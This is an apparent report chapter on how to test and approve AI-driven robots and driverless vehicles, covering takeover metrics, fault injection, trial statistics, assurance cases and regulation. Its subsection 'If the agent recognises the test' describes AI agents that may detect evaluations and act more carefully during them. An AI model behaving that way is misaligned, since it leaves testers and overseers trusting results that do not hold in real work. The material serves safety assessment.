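Critics argue that human oversight often protects the company more than the public. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. A company can put an operator in front of 20 screens, give them seconds to respond, and later blame them for not intervening.

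The Tempe case partly fits this description. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. But she was not powerless, because the NTSB believed that an attentive person could have prevented or reduced the harm. It seems right to hold her responsible for watching her phone, and Uber for relying on uninterrupted attention, which decades of research had shown to be unrealistic.

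People can recognise situations that the machine hasn't been trained to handle. A technician may see at once that a colleague's sleeve is caught in the gripper, and the robot would be more dangerous if that technician had no way to stop it. This is a good reason to let people intervene, but it doesn't show that they'll do so in time.

The vehicle companies say their remote staff are not a safeguard against collisions. Aurora requires a truck to remain safe even if nobody answers its request, for example by pulling off the freeway. Waymo likewise states in its letter that remote assistance isn't designed for real-time collision avoidance. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey replies that a vehicle that has to stop when it loses contact still relies on people.

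Both sides are partly right. A car that pulls over safely without help needs a person to finish its trip, but not to avoid a crash. It does need people for safety if it stops in front of a fire engine and can't move again by itself. The school-bus case also shows that a person can create a danger even when the software remains in control. Outsiders can't judge how large either effect is without figures on how often advice changes what a vehicle does.

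*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that human intervention gives limited protection when people lack the information, time or authority to act effectively. For each hazard where safety depends on takeover, an assessor can ask what the person would see, how many seconds they would have, and which control would prevent the harm. If any answer is missing, the assessor should not count that person as a safeguard, even if the law requires human oversight.

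The records should also make it possible to assign responsibility fairly. Liang and colleagues expect legal disputes to depend heavily on event data recorders, since a driver may respond late through carelessness or because the time allowed was too short. For remote operators, the recording should include the picture on their screen, because the robot may have had information that never reached them.

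### What to measure before accepting a takeover arrangement

A supplier's average response time leaves out most of what can go wrong. For the 20 press robots, an assessor could set limits such as these:

| Measure | What to record | Possible limit |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers completed in time | From the request until the person has stable control or has given a usable answer | 99%, with every late case ending in a safe stop |
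| Quality afterwards | Closest distance to people, hardest braking, contacts and corrections in the next minute | No broken safety limit |
| Missed requests | Times when the robot needed help but did not call, or when nobody answered | None without a safe stop |
| Needless requests | Times when the robot could safely have continued alone | Fewer than one in five |
| Workload | Time spent on requests, longest queue and the operators' own ratings | Busy for at most half of each hour |

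With 30 requests an hour, a limit of 99% still permits a late takeover about every three hours, and the robot's own protection has to cover those cases. Requests that nobody answers must count as late. If the assessor leaves them out, as many simulator studies did, an operator who ignores every difficult request could get a perfect score.

Assessors need several measures of quality, because a good result on one can hide a fault in another. Liang and colleagues give the example of a driver who keeps a long time to collision only by braking abruptly. Similarly, an operator can keep a robot far from people by stopping it so hard that its load falls off. For remote assistants, the assessor should check whether the advice was correct and whether the machine rejected incorrect advice. Waymo measures both correctness and handling time. A company that rewards its staff mainly for short handling times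 will probably get hasty answers.

Missed requests are the hardest to count, because a robot that fails to recognise a problem leaves no request in its log. Reviewers have to look for them in recordings from cameras above the aisle. Reducing needless requests can increase missed ones, since the easiest way to do so is to make the robot call less often. The assessor should therefore check the numbers of both needless and missed requests after every change to the threshold.

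Operators can rate their workload on a questionnaire such as the NASA Task Load Index, which covers mental demand, time pressure and effort. A comfortable score doesn't show that takeovers are fast enough. Eriksson and Stanton's participants reported a suitable workload even though takeovers took up to 25.7 seconds. A person who has had nothing to do for two hours may be slow to respond, so at least some of the timed trials should come without warning, late in a quiet night shift.

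## Testing with faults, people and real hardware

Testers have to measure the stopping distances, restarts and takeovers for which the assessor has set limits, and some of those measurements are dangerous on an untested robot. Testing therefore begins where a mistake can do no harm and moves towards real work in stages.

### From simulation to a pilot

For the press robot, the stages might be:

| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show | Condition for moving on |
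|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation of the robot and the site | Wrong decisions in thousands of situations | Real friction, sensor noise and delays | The agent has faced every hazard in the analysis, and the testers can explain every violation |
| Software in the loop: the robot's real control software with a simulated machine | Errors in messages, units, permissions and restart logic | How real computers and networks behave | The software blocks every forbidden command |
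| Hardware in the loop: the real controllers and network with simulated motors and sensors | Late commands and watchdogs that fail to react | Slipping loads, worn brakes and dirt | Every fault triggers the planned response in time |
| Controlled physical trials in a fenced area | Stopping distances, forces and dropped parts | How workers behave over months | The worst measured values are within their limits |
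| Limited pilot: one slow, supervised robot doing real work | Real traffic, misuse and needless calls for help | The rate of rare injuries | Full release needs a separate decision |

Timing is one reason the middle stages are necessary. Many simulators pause the simulated world until the model returns its next action, so a model that takes two seconds to respond looks as safe as one that takes a tenth of a second. In hardware-in-the-loop tests, the simulated robot keeps moving while the model computes.

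*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that physical trials are limited by how many situations the testers cover and for how long. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) describes scaled-down physical tests as cheaper and safer than full tests but less realistic. For example, the press robot could start at half speed with a foam part, but this trial would give little evidence of whether the gripper can hold a steel part.

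When the robot fails in a later stage of testing, the testers should try to reproduce the failure in simulation. If they can't, the simulator lacks something that matters, and the robot's earlier clean results there deserve less weight.

### How well simulation predicts safety

Although safety violations are harder to predict, simulators often predict quite well which robot model will complete more tasks. In *H2RBench* (2026), for instance, simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.971 (1 would be a perfect linear relationship) for robots trained on robot data alone.

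In *ManiGuard*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared three models on household tasks such as opening a drawer when an object is in the way. They ran 12 combinations of model, task and conditions, each 30 times in simulation and 30 times on a real robot arm.

| Measure | Correlation between simulation and real arm |
|---|---|
| Task completed | 0.91 |
| Task completed without a violation | 0.88 |
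| Violation | 0.09 |

The simulator ranked the three models correctly by safe success in all four settings. It also reproduced some unsafe behaviour. For example, one model knocked the object over before opening the drawer, both in simulation and on the real arm. But the simulated violation rates barely predicted the real ones.

The study has only 12 points, so the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.6. Thirty runs are also few for measuring a rate. A model that violates a limit 20% of the time could easily score 7% or 33%, and such noise weakens any correlation. Peng and colleagues add that they matched the scenes only approximately, and that a person judged the violations on the real arm while software judged them in simulation. The result therefore doesn't prove that simulators can't predict violation rates, but it is a good reason not to assume that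 a simulator with accurate success rates also has accurate violation rates.

*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta, 2026) examined individual failures rather than failure rates. A neural network steered a small wheeled rover from camera images, and the researchers disturbed small circular regions of those images. Of the disturbances that made the rover fail in simulation, 95% also made the real rover fail. But only 67% of the disturbances that caused real failures had also caused failures in simulation.

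Testers should therefore treat a simulated failure as real until they have shown otherwise, but a simulation without failures doesn't prove that the system is safe. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) argues that, even when a simulator looks realistic, only running the same test in simulation and on the robot shows whether the results carry over.

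Paired measurements can also reduce the number of real trials. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes SureSim, a method that combines many simulated runs with a few pairs to estimate real performance. How much it helps depends on the correlation *r* between the simulated and real outcomes of the same trial. In the ideal case of unlimited simulated runs, *n* real trials are as informative as

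*n* / (1 − *r*²)

real trials would be alone. With *r* = 0.9, 100 real trials count as 526, but with *r* = 0.5 they count as 133 and with *r* = 0.1 as 101. In SureSim's own low-correlation test, the simulated runs did not improve the precision at all. The method also can't help much with very rare failures, because testers need to see some failures before they can estimate *r*.

### Causing faults on purpose

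A camera might run for years before it freezes during a task. In fault injection, testers cause the fault themselves and compare the robot's response with one they wrote down beforehand. They can unplug a cable, or run a small program between the planner and the motion controller to delay, drop or alter messages.

The moment matters as much as the fault. This matrix gives the planned response to eight faults at three points in the press robot's task:

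| Fault | Driving, part on the tray | Part raised beside the press | Arm inside the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model output two seconds late | Discards the late command and stops if no new one arrives | Discards the command and holds the part still | Discards the command and withdraws along a stored path |
| Lost network | Drives slowly to a parking bay if the aisle is empty | Lowers the part onto the tray, then parks | Withdraws, lowers the part, then parks |
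| Frozen camera | Keeps the arm folded and parks using the scanner | Stops the arm and holds the part | Stops while the interlock holds the press open, and calls a person |
| False position | Stops when a second sensor disagrees | Does not reach into the press | Stops at the force limit and calls a person |
| Low battery | Drives to the charger | Lowers the part while it still has power | Withdraws, then lowers the part |
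| Conflicting instructions | Waits in a bay and asks which one applies | Returns the part to the tray and asks | Withdraws, sends no start command and asks |
| Person enters the aisle | Brakes, and continues when the aisle is clear | Stops the arm and holds the part | Keeps the base still, and withdraws only if the person is out of reach |
| Operator does not answer | Waits in a bay | Returns the part to the tray and waits | Withdraws and waits outside |

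A flat battery is a nuisance when the part is on the tray. If the arm is holding a 20-kilogram part 1.5 metres above the floor, the part has about 294 joules of potential energy, more than the whole robot's kinetic energy at full speed, and the arm's brakes and gripper have to hold it without power. The fault is even worse when the arm is inside the press, because a robot that waits too long may not have enough charge left to pull the arm out.

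Ten repetitions of each of the 24 combinations make 240 trials. Testers judge each one by the limits already set for stops and takeovers.

Faults that come and go are easy to overlook. A watchdog that waits for three missing messages in a row never reacts if the network loses two of every three. Position errors that grow slowly can also be hard to notice. Software can easily detect a sudden one-metre jump in the robot's reported position, but an error that grows by one centimetre a second reaches 20 centimetres in 20 seconds without any jump. Testers should include slow errors partly because an attacker could cause them deliberately. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists false sensor signals, jamming and corrupted data among the threats to such machines.

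Testers also need to confirm that the fault took effect. If the robot has two seconds of movement queued, a one-second delay in the model's output may change nothing, in which case the trial provides no evidence about delays. After testing, testers should remove the program that delays messages, because it could also delay a stop command in production.

### Faults that come together

Eight faults make 28 pairs, and testing each pair at the three moments in the task makes 84 combinations. Testers can start with pairs in which one fault breaks the response to the other. When the network fails, the robot drives to a parking bay, so a false position at the same time could send it into a rack. A network failure also stops the request from reaching the operator, so the operator doesn't answer.

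Pairs of faults with a shared cause deserve the most attention. Suppose the camera and the network each fail once in 1,000 hours, for one minute at a time. If the failures are independent, they overlap about once in 30 million hours. If instead one in 20 camera failures comes from a weak power supply that also cuts off the network, both fail together once in 20,000 hours, 1,500 times as often.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that redundant components may share software, communication, calibration or power. Testers should therefore create the shared fault itself, for example by lowering the supply voltage until something fails. This can reveal combinations of failures that nobody had thought of, such as a camera that freezes while the position sensor restarts at zero.

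### How many clean trials are enough

One successful emergency stop in front of visitors is weak evidence that an agent stops safely. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) argues that testing for rare events with high losses requires repeated exposure to them and a stated uncertainty. This uncertainty is simple to calculate if the trials are independent. Any trial with a violation counts as a failure, even if the agent completes the task.

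If the robot's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 299 clean trials, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Even one failure makes the claim much more expensive:

| Failures | Trials needed for "below 1%" | Trials needed for "below 0.1%" |
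|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 |

If one of the 299 trials fails, the upper bound rises from 1% to about 1.6%. The testers might want to add 174 trials to reach 473, but they have to choose the number of trials in advance. A robot with a true failure rate of exactly 1% has a 5% chance of passing the 299-trial test, and this rises to about 7.6% if it is allowed the extra trials after one failure. If the developer changes the software to fix the failure, the earlier trials don't measure the new version's failure rate.

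Good robots can also fail the test. One with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. To pass reliably, a manufacturer needs a robot with a failure rate far below the limit, or a longer test that allows some failures.

Repeating a scenario adds less evidence than it seems to. Suppose the 299 trials consist of 23 scenarios run 13 times each. If the robot always succeeds or always fails in a given scenario, the testers have only 23 independent results, and the upper bound is 12% instead of 1%. Real robots vary somewhat between repetitions, so the actual bound lies between the two.

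In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, on 36 simulated cases in which another car cut in front of it. They ran each case three times and saw no collisions. The upper bound on the collision rate would be 2.7% if all 108 runs were independent, but 8% if the outcome depended only on the case. Both bounds apply only to this mix of cut-ins, which deliberately includes many difficult ones.

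The same rule helps with pilot trials. If the press robot makes 4,400 trips in a month without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3/4,400, or about 0.07% per trip. At that rate, it would average three failures over the next 4,400 trips. However long the failure-free period is, the upper bound still allows an average of three failures in the next period with the same number of trips.

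### What driverless mileage shows

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND applied this reasoning to cars in 2016, in *Driving to Safety*. Americans were dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars did no worse, a company's cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the rate for human drivers has been around 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, so the result still roughly holds.

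Waymo has nearly covered that distance, with 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver up to June 2026, according to its *Safety Impact* page. However, the calculation requires that there be no fatal crash, whoever caused it. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit several vehicles, including an empty Waymo car waiting in traffic, and one person died. A single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. The miles also come from many software versions, while the calculation assumes one unchanging system. Waymo says it has too few miles for a separate comparison of fatal crashes.

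Its evidence on more frequent crashes is much stronger:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row represents about three crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. Even with so few crashes, chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because the 95% interval around three extends only to about nine.

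Whether the comparison is fair matters more. Waymo adjusts the benchmark to the parts of each city where its cars drive, and raises the human injury rate to account for crashes that people don't report to the police, but it doesn't adjust for the time of day. Its staff have published the method in peer-reviewed papers, the latest covering 56.7 million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that crashes between vehicles at intersections fell the most in that analysis.

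*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared federal crash reports from automated vehicles with police data on human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives the results for about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Waymo had 64 crashes that a person would normally have reported to the police, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

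The differences between cities are larger. IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco and 84% fewer in Austin. The two sources measure different outcomes over different periods, so they don't necessarily conflict, but a single national percentage hides the variation between cities.

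The IIHS researchers also had to judge which minor incidents a person would have reported. Jacobs adds in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes in the study happened on streets with speed limits under 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Lower speeds make crashes less severe. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the figures don't show how Waymo compares with an attentive driver.

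Insurance claims avoid some of the reporting problems. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), an analysis of 25.3 million Waymo miles found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall.

Together, this is good evidence that Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes than average human drivers on the streets where they operate. It doesn't extend to other companies because, as IIHS points out, they must report crashes but not mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

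### Searching for rare failures without distorting the rate

Most makers of factory robots will never have 271 million miles of experience. They can find failures faster by testing dangerous situations more often than they occur in real use, but the raw failure rate from those tests will then be too high.

Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each trial a weight, namely the probability of the situation in real work divided by its probability in the test. In this example, somebody steps out from behind a pallet on one trip in 1,000, and the testers stage it in half of their 1,000 trials:

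| Situation | Share of real trips | Share of trials | Weight | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person steps out | 0.1% | 50% | 0.002 | 5 of 500 |
| Ordinary trip | 99.9% | 50% | 1.998 | 0 of 500 |

The raw failure rate is 0.5%. The weighted rate is 5 × 0.002 / 1,000, or one failure in 100,000 trips, but that figure depends on ordinary trips never failing. After only 500 ordinary trips without a failure, the failure rate on such trips could still be up to 0.6%, and almost all real trips are ordinary. The method saves time only if most failures occur in the situations that the testers chose to stage more often.

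Liu and colleagues used importance sampling on a larger scale. They simulated whole trips through city traffic and trained the surrounding cars to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments, then weighted the results to estimate the crash rate in normal traffic. The self-driving software Autoware.Universe had about three crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The simulations also exposed a fault that made the car stop unexpectedly in some roundabouts, and the developers fixed it.

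The weights correct only for how often the simulated cars behave dangerously. If the simulated traffic differs from real traffic, the estimate will be wrong. Liu and colleagues checked this by simulating human drivers, who crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the Michigan records. This close match doesn't show that real drivers would react to an automated car in the same way.

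Other searches can't produce a failure rate. Sohail and colleagues used an algorithm that repeatedly altered disturbances to a rover's camera images to find ones that were more effective at causing failures. In the median run, 70% of the disturbances it produced caused failures, compared with 54% for an unguided search. These figures measure how well the search works. They don't show how often the rover would fail, because nobody knows how often its camera would encounter such disturbances. Testers should use the failures to guide repairs and estimate the failure rate from separate trials.

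### Tests with people nearby

An assessor needs to know how the robot behaves around people, but the most informative trials are those in which something goes wrong. Testers can resolve most of this conflict by never disabling a safeguard while a person is within reach of the robot. They keep every safeguard on when real people take part, and use a dummy instead when they freeze the camera or cover the scanner.

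A dummy on a rail can cross the aisle at 1.6 m/s hundreds of times, at the same moment in each run. But its rigid plastic leg may reflect a laser beam better than dark trousers do. To check this, testers can cut the power to the robot's motors and have people walk, crouch and carry boxes in front of its scanner. If the scanner detects people later than the dummy, the tests with the dummy underestimate the distance the robot needs to stop for a person.

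Testers can also use a real person who stays behind a fence. The person walks along the next aisle while cameras measure their position, and software shifts the measurements so that the person appears to the robot to be in front of it. Unlike a dummy on a rail, this reproduces how people hesitate, turn back or bend down. It doesn't test the robot's scanner, because the software supplies the readings.

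Trained staff should enter the aisle with the robot only after these trials, and the robot should then drive at no more than 0.3 m/s. A second person should hold a stop button that works independently of the agent. After any contact, the testers should stop the session and resume only when they understand the cause. Employees may find it hard to refuse a request from their manager, so someone outside the project should approve the trials and make sure participants can leave without giving a reason.

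Operators can take part in more realistic takeover trials because they sit in a control room while the robot moves among dummies. They can consent in advance to unannounced trials during a given month, without knowing when each trial will happen.

### If the agent recognises the test

If a machine behaves differently during tests, even a large number of clean trials can be worthless. In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to recognise emissions tests from signals such as steering wheel position and the length of the drive. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

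An AI agent might do something similar without anyone having programmed it to. Developers have reported that language models sometimes write in their reasoning that a task looks like an evaluation. It is still unclear whether agents that control machines do this too, and whether it would change how they move. The press robot would have several clues that it was being tested: dummies, a fence, no forklifts, and an instruction labelled "trial 17". It could also behave differently in the test area simply because its developers had tuned it there.

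This breaks the 3/*n* rule's assumption that the trials are representative of later work. More trials in the same fenced area don't help. The results for the scanner, brakes and stop circuit remain valid because those parts don't depend on the model, but the results for the agent's choices may no longer be valid.

Testers can remove the obvious clues that a run is a test by using ordinary job names, normal traffic and the real aisle. During the pilot, they can place a dummy in the aisle without changing anything else. They can also read the agent's written reasoning for signs that it has recognised the test, although finding none doesn't prove that it hasn't.

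A direct comparison is more informative. The testers run the same tasks equally often with and without the clues and count the violations. If there are six violations, all in runs without the clues, the probability of that split by chance is one in 64, so the clues probably make the agent more careful. If there are only three, all in runs without the clues, the probability is one in eight, and the testers need more runs before they can draw a conclusion.

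## Deciding on release and reassessing after changes

After testing, the assessor has a permission table, measured stopping distances, takeover times and several hundred trial records. Someone still has to connect these into an argument for or against letting the press robot start work.

### An assurance case for the press robot

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a specified system is acceptably safe for a specified use. Britain has required one, called a "safety case", for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after the inquiry into the Piper Alpha fire that killed 167 people.

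The argument starts from a single top claim. For the press robot, this claim could be "With planner version 4.2, its current gripper and parts of up to 20 kilograms, the robot can load the press in hall 2 without unacceptable risk to anyone there."

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that the claim also identify the operating domain, who has authority over the system, and what risk is acceptable. The operating domain here is a dry, level, 30-metre aisle that only trained staff use, with two operators on duty. The robot may drive at 1.5 m/s while its scanner shows an empty aisle and at 0.3 m/s otherwise. "Unacceptable" also needs a definition, because otherwise no test result could refute the claim. The assessor might require no severe violations in any trial and 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of trips break any limit.

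Three sub-claims support the top claim:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions: the agent cannot carry out a forbidden action | Testers sent every forbidden command by every route, and the machines rejected all of them; 299 trials had no violation | The agent may choose differently at work than in the test area |
| Stopping: the robot reaches a safe state before it injures anyone | The longest measured stops, 240 fault trials, reliability data for the scanner and brakes | The scanner cannot see behind pallets |
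| Takeover: people can get a stopped robot working again, and nobody's safety depends on their speed | Unannounced trials on the night shift, queue records, recordings of operators' screens | One network failure can stop every robot and cut off the operators |

The scanner is the weakest point because all three sub-claims depend on it. Its signal that the aisle is empty permits the higher speed, determines when the robot brakes, and lets the robot continue after a stop. The signal also protects people when a remote operator moves the robot. If a pallet hides someone from the scanner, the signal is wrong for all of these purposes.

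The staged trials in the previous section give a rough idea of how much the number of robots matters. The estimated failure rate was one in 100,000 trips, and every failure occurred when somebody stepped out from behind a pallet. At that rate, a robot that makes 4,400 trips a month would fail about once every 23 months, and a fleet of twenty would have a failure about every five weeks. Most of these failures would break a limit without injuring anyone, but an assessor who accepts the risk from one robot could reasonably refuse it for twenty.

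Further clean trials in an open aisle wouldn't close this gap. The assessor can instead release the robot on the condition that it drives at 0.3 m/s beside pallets. If pallets line five of the aisle's 30 metres, a trip takes about 33 seconds instead of 20, which the factory can probably tolerate. A camera above the aisle would let the robot keep its normal speed, but the assessor would need separate evidence that the camera works reliably.

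The people who write assurance cases usually want the system to be released, which is a well-known weakness of these cases. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that its writers had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. A sensible precaution is to have someone outside the project write the strongest case against release and to show the assessor both cases.

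### Levels for the strength of a claim

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, published in July 2026, proposes six levels for comparing such claims. These levels grade how well evidence and safeguards justify trusting a robot for a given use, whereas the SAE levels for cars describe who drives and who responds to a failure.

| Level | What the evidence has to support |
|---|---|
| T0 | No claim yet, as with a prototype at a trade fair |
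| T1 | Narrow, mostly predefined behaviour within independent physical limits, under constant supervision |
| T2 | Selected skills with runtime monitoring, where a person must still step in promptly |
| T3 | A complete task, including recovery from specified problems, in validated conditions |
| T4 | Several tasks or combinations of skills, with foreseeable failures resolved without immediate human help |
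| T5 | A justified claim that reassessment keeps valid while tasks, models and sites change |

An assessor rates five things: capability, safety, the dependability of the hardware and software, the evidence, and how the operator governs the system in use. The level can't be higher than the weakest safety-critical rating. The press robot performs a complete task, so its owner might aim for T3. If the factory has no procedure for changes and incidents, the robot won't reach T3, however well it loads parts.

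A level applies to one combination of robot, task, tools and surroundings, so a supplier who advertises "a T3 robot" hasn't said which task, tools and surroundings the level covers. A robot with a very general model may reach only T1 or T2, while a simple industrial machine could reach T4 in a tightly limited domain.

The levels are not fully separate from the agent's freedom, because T4 requires a machine to handle foreseeable failures without immediate human help. A robot under constant supervision therefore can't reach T4, even with excellent evidence. The proposal also leaves numerical thresholds to future standards for each industry, so two assessors could assign different levels to the same robot. It has no legal force, and the survey describes it as an analytical scheme rather than a certification scheme. For now, the levels are most useful as a checklist for finding what a supplier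 has left out.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation is the main law for robots in European factories. It applies from January 20, 2027, replacing a 2006 directive. Dealers may continue to sell machines that were already lawfully on the market under the directive.

Who assesses conformity depends on the type of machine and on whether AI performs a safety function. A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess conformity.

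| Product | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| A machine outside the regulation's list of higher-risk products | The manufacturer |
| A listed product such as a person-detecting scanner or a hand-loaded metal press | The manufacturer, if it follows harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the relevant requirements; otherwise a notified body |
| A safety function that relies on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" | A notified body, in every case |

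The press robot's manufacturer can probably assess it without a notified body if the AI only plans the work and a conventional scanner and controller protect people. But if a self-evolving model decides when to brake for a person, a notified body has to assess that system.

The regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term clearly covers a model that keeps learning on the factory floor. It's less clear whether it covers a neural network whose weights change only when the supplier installs an update. A manufacturer that relies on the narrower reading, which excludes such networks, should have the authorities' view in writing.

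A factory can also count as a manufacturer in law without selling anything. The definition of machinery includes several machines arranged and controlled to work as a whole, so a factory that links a bought robot to its own press in this way, for its own use, may be responsible for assessing the combination. The combination's stop controls must also be able to stop the press if it would be dangerous to keep it running. The robot's safety controller in the earlier example cannot do this.

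Control systems with self-evolving behaviour must also not cause actions outside the machine's defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times. If software performs a safety function in such a machine, the system must record data about its safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires a high-risk AI system to have human overseers who can understand its limits, override it and stop it in a safe state. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for listed uses, which include safety components in electricity and gas supply, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

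The same amendment removed machinery from direct application of most of the AI Act. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2, 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* concludes that machine makers should not, in principle, need a separate assessment under the AI Act. The new requirements must reflect Article 14, among other provisions. The list of provisions does not include Article 26, which requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Unless general workplace-safety law fills this gap, a machine could have a well-designed stop button but be overseen by someone with neither the training nor the authority to use it.

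### The UN draft and China's guidelines

Road vehicles fall largely outside the Machinery Regulation. On June 24, 2026, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum approved a regulation for automated driving systems that extends well beyond the lane-keeping covered by Regulation No. 157. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) says the new regulation is built around a safety case and a safety management system. According to S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems*, manufacturers will have to support their claims with methods such as simulation, track tests and real-world tests.

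In early December 2026, the regulation, draft No. 185, was not yet legally adopted, although some headlines say it was. In a notice dated July 30, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties to the underlying treaty six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the draft will count as adopted and enter into force the same day. The earliest likely date is the end of January 2027.

Under that treaty, a government authority approves a vehicle type and other parties recognise the approval, so self-assessment is not enough. The forum also adopted a parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which countries have to write into their own law. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) expects Canada to update its vehicle standards in the coming years.

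China's science ministry published ethical guidelines for the research and development of intelligent robots on November 30, 2026. Global Times reports that robots must remain under effective human supervision and that people must be able to pause, adjust or terminate them. For robots that keep learning, developers must define the limits of autonomous decisions and the points at which a person must confirm an action. According to the technology site IT之家, the guidelines also call for a new risk assessment and, if necessary, a new ethics review when a robot receives a major technical update, gains a new function or greater autonomy, or is used in a new setting.

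The guidelines are not a statute, and they mainly address developers rather than factories that buy finished robots. Like the Implementation Opinions from May, they may still influence what Chinese buyers and later regulations require.

### What invalidates a release

The top claim names a planner version, a gripper, a maximum load and a hall, and each of these can change. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists further changes that can invalidate a claim, including recalibrated sensors, a different network, new users and newly discovered hazards. For the press robot, this table gives a starting point:

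| Change | Tests to repeat | Results that usually still hold |
|---|---|---|
| New planner version | Task trials, forbidden commands, faults in the model's output, missed and needless calls for help | Braking distance, scanner range, stop circuit |
| New motion model | The same tests, plus contact forces and stops in the middle of arm movements | Scanner range, press interlock |
| New gripper or heavier part | Reach, stopping distance, grip without power, forces, faults with a raised part | Login and network tests |
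| New site or layout | Hazard analysis, blind spots, braking on the new floor, network faults, blocked exits, a new pilot | Reliability data for components, if conditions are similar |
| Fewer operators or new shifts | Takeover times, queues, a fault that stops all robots | Measurements on the robot alone |
| New scanner or safety software | Every stop, speed limit and interlock that depends on it, and the reliability calculation | The planner's choice of tasks, if its inputs stay the same |

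Even a modest increase in load can make the existing protective distance too short. If the loaded robot's weight rises from 200 to 240 kilograms and the braking force stays the same, it needs 0.6 seconds and 45 centimetres to stop from full speed, instead of 0.5 seconds and 37.5 centimetres. With the larger allowance for a person's reach, the protective distance grows from 2.34 to 2.57 metres. If nobody adjusts the scanner, it triggers the stop when a person is already 23 centimetres too close.

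A change in staffing can invalidate the release decision even if the robots stay the same. If the factory cuts its operators from two to one, the queue for help in the earlier 20-robot calculation keeps growing, and a robot blocking an exit may wait far longer.

An agent's behaviour can change without a new version number. The press robot's planner runs in the cloud, where the supplier could replace the model overnight. The purchase contract should fix the version and require notice before any change. The agent's long-term memory also changes its behaviour, so the factory should save a copy of the tested memory and limit what the agent can add to it.

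The legal threshold for reassessment is higher than the engineering one. Under the Machinery Regulation, a "substantial modification" is a change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that creates a hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve modifying the safety control system, or new measures to ensure stability or strength. Whoever makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's duties. A new planner that violates its permissions twice as often might not meet this definition if the existing guards are still sufficient, but it would invalidate the assurance case.

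A release should also have an end date, perhaps after a year, because brakes wear and workers' habits change even if nobody installs an update.

### The dispute over model updates

AI developers can release new models faster than a factory can test them. If each trial takes five minutes, the 299 task trials and 240 fault trials take about 45 hours. Showing a failure rate below 0.1% would take 2,995 trials without a failure, or about 250 hours, which is more than six working weeks.

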